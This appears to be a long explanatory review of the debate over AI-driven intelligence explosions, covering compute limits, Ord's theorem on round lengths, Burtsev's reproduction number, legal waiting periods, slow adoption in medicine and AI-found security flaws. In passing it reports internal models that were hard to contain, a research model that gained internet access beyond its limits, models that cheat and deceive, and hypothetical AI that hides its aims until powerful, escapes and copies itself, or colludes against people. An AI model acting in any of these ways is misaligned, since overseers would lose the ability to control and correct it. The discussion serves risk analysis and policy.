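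If that is right, Anthropic's doubled pace is weak evidence for a software intelligence explosion, which would have to continue without new chips. This doesn't mean progress will slow soon, since companies are still buying chips as fast as they can. But dependence on chips would give governments more control. Tadepalli concludes that it favours rules restricting the computing power used for research, whereas Eth and Davidson warn that rules based on hardware would quickly become outdated if software could improve without new chips.

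The cause of the acceleration also matters to Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra summarises this as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI rather than more computing power. Cotra reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold, but Tadepalli's argument makes the condition about AI being the cause less certain. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold.

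By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October that its own progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

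Weeks later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The two statements may both be true. If improvements get harder to find, a company needs more and more research labour just to keep progress steady, and AI can provide it. AI could then be a major factor in DeepMind's progress without making that progress faster than before. More frequent releases don't prove that progress has sped up, because a company can release smaller improvements more often. Still, DeepMind's steady index is good evidence against expecting Anthropic's doubling everywhere that AI writes the code.

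*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) supports both sides in part. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in models' abilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations in training, fewer than outsiders had estimated. So a company can make large gains without enormous training runs, and a software intelligence explosion would depend on such gains. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, as the sceptics have argued.

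Those training figures may also mean that an explosion could start sooner than Forethought assumed but would have less room for efficiency gains. If AI could automate AI research after 10²⁶ training calculations instead of 10²⁸, it would be only 100 times less efficient than a human learner, not 10,000 times.

### Do researchers know how much AI helps them?

Companies often ask their staff how much faster AI makes them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticised the small sample and how Anthropic framed the questions, and noted that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately.

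METR had good reason to doubt people's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work. In a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, it gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks from projects they knew well and allowed AI tools on about half of them. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

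The slowdown is very weak evidence about current agents, which are far better than the tools in that trial. The error in the programmers' estimates is more worrying, because better tools don't necessarily make people better at judging how long a task would have taken without them. Even an accurate figure for programming wouldn't show how much AI speeds up research as a whole. If programming takes up half of a project and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole project becomes only 1.8 times as fast. A shortage of chips may then become the main cause of delay, since researchers who write code faster will have more experiments waiting to run.

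### Experiments that could settle it

More statistics on past research probably won't resolve the dispute, because the number of researchers, computing power and model size all grew together. Whitfill and Wu want to run randomised trials instead. A company could randomly assign different amounts of computing power to similar research teams and compare how much each team improves a training method.

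Agents would make such a trial much more informative, since a company can easily vary their number. If it quadrupled the labour and kept the chips fixed, the formula predicts that progress would be 2 times as fast with *ρ* near zero and 1.6 times as fast with *ρ* at −1. Few experiments could reliably detect that difference. With 100 times the labour, progress would be 10 times as fast in the first case and 2 times as fast in the second, which even a rough experiment should distinguish.

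Another test would show whether small experiments can substitute for large ones. Researchers could collect many improvements that agents found using small models, then try all of them on models 10, 100 and 1,000 times as large. If most still helped, near-frontier experiments would be much less of a bottleneck. The failures would be just as useful, provided the researchers also tried some ideas that had looked bad in small models.

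A related experiment would train models with each combination of old and new algorithms and old and new data, to measure how much each contributed to recent gains. If most of the gains came from data, AI might need far more than better algorithms to keep improving on the same chips.

The full-sized versions of these tests cost about as much as training a leading model, so only a few companies could run them, and they might prefer not to publish the results. But they could share simpler figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research is done by AI and how they divide their computing power. A few years of such figures from several companies would let Whitfill and Wu replace their assumption that research always gets a third as much computing power as training, and show which of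 their two answers still holds.

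## How do delays in each round of improvement limit acceleration?

Even a company with all the chips it wanted would have to finish one AI system before that system could help build the next. The equation economists use for AI that improves itself omits this wait and assumes that every small gain in ability immediately starts producing further gains. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord points out that real improvement comes in rounds and shows that this makes the most extreme kind of growth much harder to achieve.

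Ord compares the process to the howl when a microphone picks up its own speaker. Each time the sound travels from the speaker to the microphone, it comes out louder. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, short enough for a smooth curve to describe the rise well. But a round of AI development can take months or years.

### Ord's theorem

Ord calls the time needed for one full round the generation time. *T*ₙ is the length of round *n*, *A*ₙ is the system's capability after *n* rounds, and Δ*A*ₙ = *A*ₙ₊₁ − *A*ₙ is the gain from the next round. The theorem says that capability becomes infinite by some finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity, only if two things are true:

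- the round lengths *T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … add up to a finite total, and
- the gains add up without limit.

If both are true, a singularity is certain.

If the round lengths add up to infinity, only a finite number of rounds can finish by 2040, or by any other date. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability in 2040 is also finite, though it may be very large. If the gains add up to 50, capability never gets more than 50 above where it began, even after infinitely many rounds. But if the round lengths add up to four years and the gains add up to infinity, all the rounds finish within four years, and capability passes every level in that time.

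Rounds of improvement can keep getting shorter without producing a singularity. If they take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their lengths shrink towards zero but add up to infinity, because the third and fourth rounds together take more than half a year, as do the fifth to eighth, the ninth to sixteenth, and so on. In that case no singularity can occur, even if each round multiplies capability by more than the last.

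If round *n* instead takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, the total time is finite, and even small, shrinking gains of 1/*n* per round produce a singularity. Yet the hundredth round takes 3.49 days, compared with 3.65 days when round *n* takes 1/*n* years. Nobody could predict from such a small difference whether a real process would explode, and Ord warns that measurements near the borderline will be of little use.

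### Doublings that finish in four years

Ord takes his main example from Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematical theory of learning. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Solomonoff noted that the cost of computing halved about every four years. He expected it to halve every two years once there was as much AI working on computer science as there were people. If spending on AI researchers then continued at a steady rate, his equations reached infinity in about 11 years. He took this to mean that the equations would break down before then, but still thought it very likely that the AI research community would grow at least a hundredfold in that time.

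In Ord's simpler version, computers take two years to double in speed. AI researchers running on them then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. The total is 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years. Now suppose that no round can take less than three months:

| Doublings completed | Years needed with no minimum | Years needed with a three-month minimum |
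|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 3.875 | 4 |
| 6 | 3.94 | 4.25 |
| 9 | 3.99 | 5 |

The minimum does not affect the first four doublings. After that, computers double in speed four times a year, so they become 16 times as fast every year. By the end of year five they are 512 times as fast as at the start. Growth no longer reaches a singularity, but it is still extremely fast.

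Growth could be even faster, because a minimum round length doesn't limit how much each round achieves. If four three-month rounds multiplied capability by 2, 4, 8 and 16, it would rise 1,024-fold in a year and, if the pattern continued, another 67 million-fold in the next. Ord finds it plausible that each round will instead multiply capability by about the same amount. In that case, growth would speed up while the rounds were getting shorter, continue at a fast exponential rate once they couldn't get shorter, and level off as the systems approached some limit.

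The theorem rules out a singularity if rounds have a minimum length, but progress could still be dangerously fast. Ord gives the example of AI that makes research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration. People would then have to deal with a decade of progress every year. In a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he said that AI improving itself probably wouldn't set off an intelligence explosion, but that he still found one credible.

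### What keeps a round from shrinking?

Training is the most obvious delay. It takes about three months to train a leading model, according to *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software* (2025), which Forethought describes as a rough research note. But a company can use better software to shorten training instead of making the model smarter. If an improvement halves the computing needed, the company can train an equally good model in half the time, provided it can still spread the work across its chips.

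Forethought estimates that software would have to double in efficiency about five times before the pace of software progress doubled. Accounting for retraining, it would take six doublings, because the company would use the extra one to halve the training time. Acceleration would take only about 20% longer. But if one doubling would otherwise have been enough, it would now take two, so retraining slows the most extreme scenarios far more than the moderate ones.

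The delay is also longer if automation comes suddenly, before companies have had time to shorten their training runs. In one of Forethought's simulations, software reaches infinity in 5 months without retraining. With retraining, it takes 16 months if the first training run lasts 100 days, and 10 months if it lasts 30 days.

Some improvements don't require a new model, since an agent can rewrite its own instructions and tools in seconds. Ord expects these gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same, so they can't replace the slower rounds for long.

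Experiments also take time that extra researchers can't remove. In a training run, each adjustment to the weights depends on the one before, so a company can't do them all at once. More chips let it run more experiments at the same time, but shortening a single long experiment requires better technology, such as faster chips. Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, describes this limit and a second one, coordination, since a million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid duplicating one another's work.

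Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that whether and when an explosion happens depends on how quickly companies get better at dividing up research. If they improve as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, an explosion can go ahead as the usual models predict. If they improve more slowly, it may come later, or research may speed up without continuing to accelerate. Trammell still thinks an explosion is likely, but says researchers have barely studied how well AI research can be divided up.

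Hardware has the longest rounds. Ord estimates that developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips would take decades. Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* adds that the time between starting a project and releasing a product grows with the amount of computing. A software intelligence explosion wouldn't need to wait for new chips, but it would also lack the faster chips that could shorten its experiments.

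### Safety checks and waiting periods

Companies can also lengthen a round on purpose. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in November that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him saying the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft.

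In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also calls for a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. Companies would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time.

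A 60-day wait would set what Ord calls a minimum generation time. It would allow at most about six rounds a year, so a singularity would be impossible if the rule covered every improvement. But a rule that covered only "significantly" better models would still allow many small improvements without a wait.

Two forecasts suggest the wait would cause only a modest delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. A 60- to 90-day wait would then postpone the full automation of AI research by about 2 months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days.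 The two forecasts aren't independent, because both use models from the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works.

A delay sets research back by less than its full length because researchers keep working with the previous model. Suppose a new model would make research 20% faster than the old one. In a 60-day wait, the company does as much research as it would in 50 days with the new model, so it loses 10 days. If the new model would double the pace, the company loses 30 days. Waiting periods, like retraining, therefore slow growth most when each model is a big improvement on the last.

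Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day promise hopelessly inadequate. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach a critical level. Six 14-day waits would then delay that level by at most 84 days, and by less in practice because research would continue during them. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

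### A reproduction number for AI research

Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences asks whether each gain produces a larger one in the next round. Epidemiologists use a similar test for diseases: an outbreak grows if each infected person infects more than one other. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a reproduction number for AI research,

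*R* = *χa*/*σ*.

Here, *a* is how much a small gain in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research. *χ* is the fraction of this benefit that remains after testing, training and all the other steps toward the next system. *σ* is how much harder the gain makes research, because the easiest ideas have already been used.

Suppose an improvement could make later research 3% more productive, half of that benefit survives, and the improvement also makes further progress 1% harder. Then *R* is 1.5, and the improvement's effects grow from round to round. If only a quarter of the benefit survives, perhaps because most of the AI's proposals fail their tests, *R* is 0.75 and the effects die away.

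The delay before a gain improves later research, *τ*, limits the growth rate of the effects to at most (ln *R*)/*τ*, but doesn't affect whether *R* is above 1. If *R* is 1.5 and *τ* is six months, the advantage from an early gain can grow at most 1.5-fold every six months, or 2.25-fold a year. With a three-month delay, the limit is about fivefold a year. Extra chips or staff can bring growth closer to the limit, but can't raise the limit unless they also increase *R* or shorten the delay.

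*R* also changes as research gets harder. In Burtsev's main example, *σ* reaches twice its original value when AI is halfway to the limit of the current approach, and ten times when AI is 90% of the way there. *R* eventually falls below 1, which ends the self-amplifying growth unless someone finds a new approach with more room for improvement.

Burtsev simulates several cases with a six-month delay. He places broad human-like competence halfway to the limit and superintelligence at 80%, and sets the pace without feedback so that AI reaches broad competence in 24 years, in line with expert surveys. The highest values of *R* below follow from his formula:

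| Highest *R* | Years to broad competence | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 24 | 72 |
| 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 1.1 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback to illustrate different possibilities, so these results aren't forecasts. But the last row shows that a delay may give little protection. AI goes from broad competence to superintelligence in 0.45 years, which is less than the six-month delay. Earlier improvements have already made research so fast that this final stretch ends before the newly competent AI can contribute to it.

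Growth can also be fast while *R* is below 1, for example when a company buys more chips. *R* can be above 1 for the whole industry even if it is below 1 at every company. Suppose a gain at either of two companies leads to a further gain 0.6 times as large at the same company and another 0.6 times as large at its rival. Together, the new gains are 1.2 times as large as the original, so gains grow with each round as long as the companies keep learning from each other.

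### The missing measurements

Neither model measures how much better AI gets at improving AI. Ord calculates the effects of different gains per round but doesn't estimate the gains, and Burtsev says researchers still need to measure the feedback directly. Liu and colleagues use the word "improver" for whatever proposes changes to an AI system, tests them and decides which to keep. To find out whether improvements make AI better at producing further improvements, researchers would have to test whether each new improver produces larger gains than the last one did from the same starting point.

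Existing measures of capability can't fill this gap. Ord notes that even an infinite METR time horizon would only mean that an AI was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test. The AI might still be poor at learning from a few examples or at coming up with new ideas.

The models also leave out whether people can catch and correct mistakes. A three-month round could include ten weeks of safety testing or none, and *T*ₙ would be the same.

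The length of a round is easier to measure, and Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report it, especially for the main training run and for reinforcement learning. But a company can shorten its rounds by making smaller improvements, so it would also need to report the gain from each round.

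## Do slow adoption and regulation hold back the danger?

An AI company could build a better system every month while hospitals and banks kept using years-old software. Narayanan and Kapoor think this gap between what AI can do and what people use it for will keep AI's effects gradual, however fast the technology improves.

### From invention to everyday use

"AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, divides the path from new AI methods to widespread use into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or company's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the product's spread through society, which may require companies to reorganise and governments to change laws. In an example from Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, a new language model is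 an invention, a better legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion means persuading large numbers of law firms to adopt the tool.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benefits and risks arise mainly when people use AI, so society has many chances to shape both. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they conclude that "we don't have to fret as much about the speed of capability development". They apply this even to AI that improves itself, because many of the limits on its power are outside the system. For example, a system that rewrote its own code would still need a licence to practise medicine.

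Suppose a hospital wants an agent to adjust patients' medication. The agent has to be reliable even in odd cases its testers never thought of. The hospital's lawyers want to know who pays if it harms someone. Engineers have to connect it to the patient records, and nurses have to learn when to overrule it. A regulator may need to approve it, and privacy law may stop the hospital from sharing the data the developer needs to correct its mistakes. A more intelligent agent would help with reliability and perhaps the engineering, but much less with the rest.

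Narayanan and Kapoor support this with a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most relied on statistical techniques that were decades old, and none used transformers. They attribute the slow adoption mainly to safety concerns, since complex models fail in ways that are hard to anticipate. But some of the agencies using these tools may have had little to gain from newer models, because an old formula can work about as well on a small table of data.

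Their historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power had little visible effect on productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, which also meant hiring and training workers differently. AI doesn't usually require a new building, so companies may adapt to it faster.

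### Utah's prescribing pilots

These obstacles should be strongest in medicine, and Utah is testing how quickly they can be removed. The state's AI office can waive a rule for one product for up to 12 months if the agency that regulates the profession agrees. In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began using AI there to issue new prescriptions for acne. A patient answers questions and scans their face with a phone. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system can only choose from preapproved treatments applied to the skin and doesn't cover severe acne.

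Doctors check less as the evidence builds. The details about Nolla come from the company's own account in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). The Utah Department of Commerce describes a similar arrangement for Legion Health, whose AI refills prescriptions that a doctor has already written.

| | Nolla Health (new prescriptions) | Legion Health (refills) |
|---|---|---|
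| Doctors check before the prescription goes out | first 100 patients | first 250 requests |
| Doctors check afterwards | up to 500 patients | next 1,000 requests |
| Doctors check a sample | 10% each month | random sample each month |
| Agreement with doctors needed to advance | 95% | over 98%, then over 99% |

To advance, Nolla also needs the state's written approval, and no patient can have suffered serious harm. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. A company that misses a target stays at its current stage, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

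Small stages provide only limited reassurance. If none of the first 100 patients is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level, or 0.6% with 500 patients. That rate would be unacceptable for a heart drug, but serious harm from acne cream is already very unlikely. The state says it demands more evidence when the possible harm is greater and harder to undo.

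Nolla is also liable for its mistakes. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids the company to disclaim responsibility for medical harm in its terms of service. Every prescription in these pilots carries a licensed doctor's name, and companies must buy malpractice insurance or show that they can cover claims themselves.

An earlier pilot shows how slow this can be. Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, and after about three months of use a clinician still had to authorise every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but the office had no robust evidence of benefits. According to a State of Utah presentation, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. The state nevertheless raised the requirement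 for advancing from 250 prescriptions in total to 250 in each group of medicines.

Doctors resisted too. The Utah Medical Board (2026) complained that the state had gone ahead without consulting it, and warned that patients who keep getting refills without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board has since set up a working group that reviews proposals with the AI office.

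Yet Utah went from its first agreement on refills to AI-issued new prescriptions in about a year, which is quick for medicine. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal law technically don't let AI programs handle prescriptions. Utah waived its own requirements, and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it didn't plan to intervene. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can't waive federal law, and questioned whether Nolla's app is a medical device that needs federal review. Regulation can therefore slow adoption considerably, but officials can waive rules much faster than a factory owner can rebuild a factory.

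### How far has AI spread?

AI is already widely used. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports 1.2 billion weekly users, and *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (PPC Land, 2026) reports over a billion monthly users for Google's app.

Narayanan and Kapoor warn in their guide that "deployment is not diffusion", because people can have access to a tool without relying on it. Almost a year after OpenAI added models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. Most American doctors said in a survey that they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. These figures are old, so current use is probably much heavier.

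The effect on jobs is visible but small, even in work that chatbots do well. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, 2026) found that global call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, a fall of less than 2% a year. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots, which suggests but does not prove a link. In the Philippines, contact centres and similar businesses added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to their industry association (*AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*, The Straits Times, 2026).

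The economist Jason Furman estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres has raised American output by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% counting the accompanying stock market boom. Much of the money went on imports, which don't add to domestic output. These are effects of spending on AI, but Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from using it "debatable and not large".

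### Why so many users and so little growth?

Part of the answer is that many people use AI only occasionally. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The study estimated the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125–0.875 percentage points. This implies that people got about 25% more done while using AI, but used it so little that the gain across the economy was barely noticeable.

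AI may also speed up parts of a job that weren't causing the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor think earlier software has already made many easily automated tasks quick, while the slowest tasks depend on regulation or other outside constraints. If an architect finishes plans in one day instead of two weeks but the council still takes six months to approve them, the client can start building only about 6% sooner.

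Some gains cancel out. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write longer arguments, each lawyer produces more, but the court doesn't settle any more disputes. Their guide finds similar competition in scientific research.

Output can therefore grow slowly even when AI is very capable, as it did when electric motors were. Productivity statistics would also be a poor warning of danger, because an agent could become extremely good at something dangerous without affecting output.

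### The first harmful use

In a discussion with Narayanan, Cotra replies that the first disastrous use matters more than how long the most cautious adopters wait, especially if that use is illegitimate and regulation doesn't restrain it.

Suppose 999 organisations wait twenty years before giving an agent control of anything important, and one does it next week. The danger then begins next week, even though the average wait is still almost twenty years.

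For most uses, this isn't very alarming. A reckless clinic could harm its own patients, but the other 999 would learn from its mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. This is a good answer to the fear of an AI that takes instructions too literally, but a weaker one to the fear of an AI that behaves well until it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor call that kind of deception "a mere engineering problem" and expect AI to help detect it.

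Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also depends on people being able to trace harm to its cause. When a self-driving car crashes, it's clear which company built it, and regulators can take away the company's licence. They concede that this hasn't worked for social media, where researchers still disagree about what harm the recommendation algorithms do and regulators have been slow to act. They also leave military AI out of their analysis.

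Cotra's point is most worrying where one user could harm millions of people. She asked Narayanan what he would do if a trial found that AI could guide high-school students through making smallpox. He said governments should focus on other obstacles to making it, such as screening orders for the necessary materials. But he said he could support some form of pause if the evidence was compelling and the pause would keep attackers from gaining the ability.

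Screening can stop terrorists and others who ignore the law, because they still have to buy materials from companies that obey it. The obstacles that slow down a hospital, such as the need for malpractice insurance, don't stop these people.

### Inside the companies

An AI company can start using its own model for research the day training ends, without waiting for customers or regulators. It already has the computers and the data, and its staff know the model better than anyone, though they still have to check its work.

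Cotra worried that companies would put most of their effort into building more powerful AI and sell just enough to pay for it. The outside world would then see little change for a while, followed by a great deal at once. Narayanan thought this unlikely because, in his view, AI has to learn from real use.

But he also said it would be very strong evidence against his view if companies were letting AI lead teams, make purchasing decisions and move large sums of money internally. The AI use described in Google DeepMind's October report falls well short of this, since most code changes still needed a person.

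Companies' internal models appear to be pulling ahead of their products. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse, but it would also leave fewer outsiders able to see what the most capable models did. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

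OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a problem that arose before any release. A research model gained limited internet access, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly point out that people noticed and responded. But the episode is hard to reconcile with a theory that risks arrive mainly with deployment, unless "deployment" includes running a model in a laboratory.

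They accept that something like this could undermine their position. In a footnote to their guide, they say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, by which they mean something well beyond the help AI gives researchers today.

### Breaking into computers

Cybersecurity is the best place to test whether slow adoption protects anyone, because attackers can use a new model immediately and the results are partly public. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to favour defenders, who can find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers find them. Narayanan told Cotra that if more capable AI shifted the balance towards attackers, he would reconsider and take the shift as evidence that there is a level of ability at which developers should consider slowing down.

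In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because it was so good at hacking. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software. Cloud Security Alliance's *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity* reports that, in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step break-in, which would take a human team an estimated twenty hours. It got stuck on a simulated industrial control system.

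In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but couldn't tell how much better Mythos was at finding them in practice. So Anthropic's restriction gave defenders a useful but temporary advantage. In June, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

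Security has not obviously collapsed since then. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reports that the number of flaws recorded that year had passed 100,000 by mid-November, and the security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

If that steady percentage applies to both years' totals, the number of recorded flaws that attackers exploited roughly doubled, from about 700 of those recorded in 2025 to about 1,400 of those recorded in 2026. The percentage does suggest that attackers haven't been able to use most of what AI finds. But it doesn't measure how much damage each attack did, and it leaves out any flaw that attackers found and kept secret.

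### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Defenders face many of the same obstacles as a hospital that wants to use AI. When an agent reports a flaw, a maintainer has to confirm it is real, write a fix and make sure the fix doesn't break anything else. Then everyone who uses the software has to install the new version, because an attacker needs only one important system that hasn't been updated.

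Anthropic keeps a public list of flaws its AI has found. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports on a critical review by VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Only about 4% of these were marked as fixed. The article appeared in November, about seven months after the restricted release, which is roughly the lead that Epoch estimated.

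The true figure may be better than 4%. Anthropic may have reported many of the flaws only recently, and maintainers may have fixed some without anyone updating the ledger. Some flaws may also be too minor to be urgent. Well-funded defenders can move faster. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, 2026) reports that the company fixed that many in October alone, more than in any earlier full year. A volunteer who maintains a small program in the evenings can't work that fast, even if banks and hospitals depend on it.

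AI can both find flaws and write repairs, so some of this backlog could shrink quickly. Narayanan points to a contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, that ended in 2016 and in which automated attackers and defenders fought each other. Defences had to respond within seconds instead of days or weeks, and he thinks defenders need that speed to have the advantage. But a hospital can't let an agent rewrite its ventilators' software within seconds, for much the same reason that Utah has doctors check its prescriptions for acne cream.

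## Would slower growth make catastrophe less likely?

Suppose the sceptics are right, and a system that could have arrived in three years takes ten. Scarce chips and cautious hospitals can delay a dangerous system, but people would still have to learn how to control it. If companies spend the extra seven years only on making models more capable, they will build the same system later without understanding it any better.

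Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe the problem as a gap,

*G*(*t*) = *C*_AI(*t*) − *C*_control(*t*),

where the first term is what AI can do at time *t* and the second is people's ability to understand, monitor and stop it. Slower growth in the first term helps only if the second keeps growing. Nobody can yet measure the two on a common scale, so the formula is really a reminder to ask about both. Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that a gap can be unsafe even if it has stopped widening.

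### What the extra time could buy

When capabilities grow in smaller steps, people have more chances to see a system fail before one can do irreparable harm. Suppose each model that is capable enough to misbehave, but too weak to do lasting damage, has a 20% chance of failing visibly. The chance of at least one warning is then 49% if companies build three such models before a dangerous one, and 93% if they build twelve. This assumes that people are watching for failures, and that the models don't hide their aims until they are strong enough to act on them.

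Extra time can also help safety researchers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares safety research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do cheat and deceive, so researchers can study these behaviors directly. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

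How much a delay helps depends on whether the research needs more capable models. If learning to control a very capable system takes six years and the system is three years away, halving the pace of AI development gives researchers the full six years. But if each stage of the research requires a more capable model, halving the pace of AI development also halves the pace of the research, and researchers gain nothing. Amodei's argument is therefore strongest for problems that current models already have.

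Lifland thinks a year or two is far too little, and that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, even if AI helps with the safety research. Both men are guessing about research that nobody has done yet. Legislatures also need time, since a law that takes two years to pass would come too late for a system that arrives in one year.

### Gradual change or hidden change?

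Narayanan expects people to have time to respond and to use it. He told Cotra that the effect on the rest of the world will be gradual, whatever happens inside AI companies. He thinks people should assume that every model can escape its developer and copy itself. If weak models spread first, they cause small problems, and society builds defences like an immune system. A policy of preventing every escape may work for years, but if it ever fails, people will face a strong model without having practised on weaker ones.

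This argument is convincing for dangers that come in small versions, such as hacking, but less so for an engineered disease, where the first serious failure might kill millions.

Narayanan's defences rely partly on AI systems to keep other AI systems in check, but Cotra worried that badly aligned systems might cooperate against people instead. She also doubted that the warnings would come in time, because companies might use their best AI mainly for AI research until very late.

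When she asked why he expected plenty of warning, Narayanan gave three answers. He thinks progress is continuous by default, and that researchers can make it more so by measuring the right things. He also said that without continuity, the case for intervention would be similar in structure to the case for preparing for aliens who might land tomorrow. The third answer is a reason to want a measurable sign before taking burdensome action, but it doesn't make such a sign any more likely to appear.

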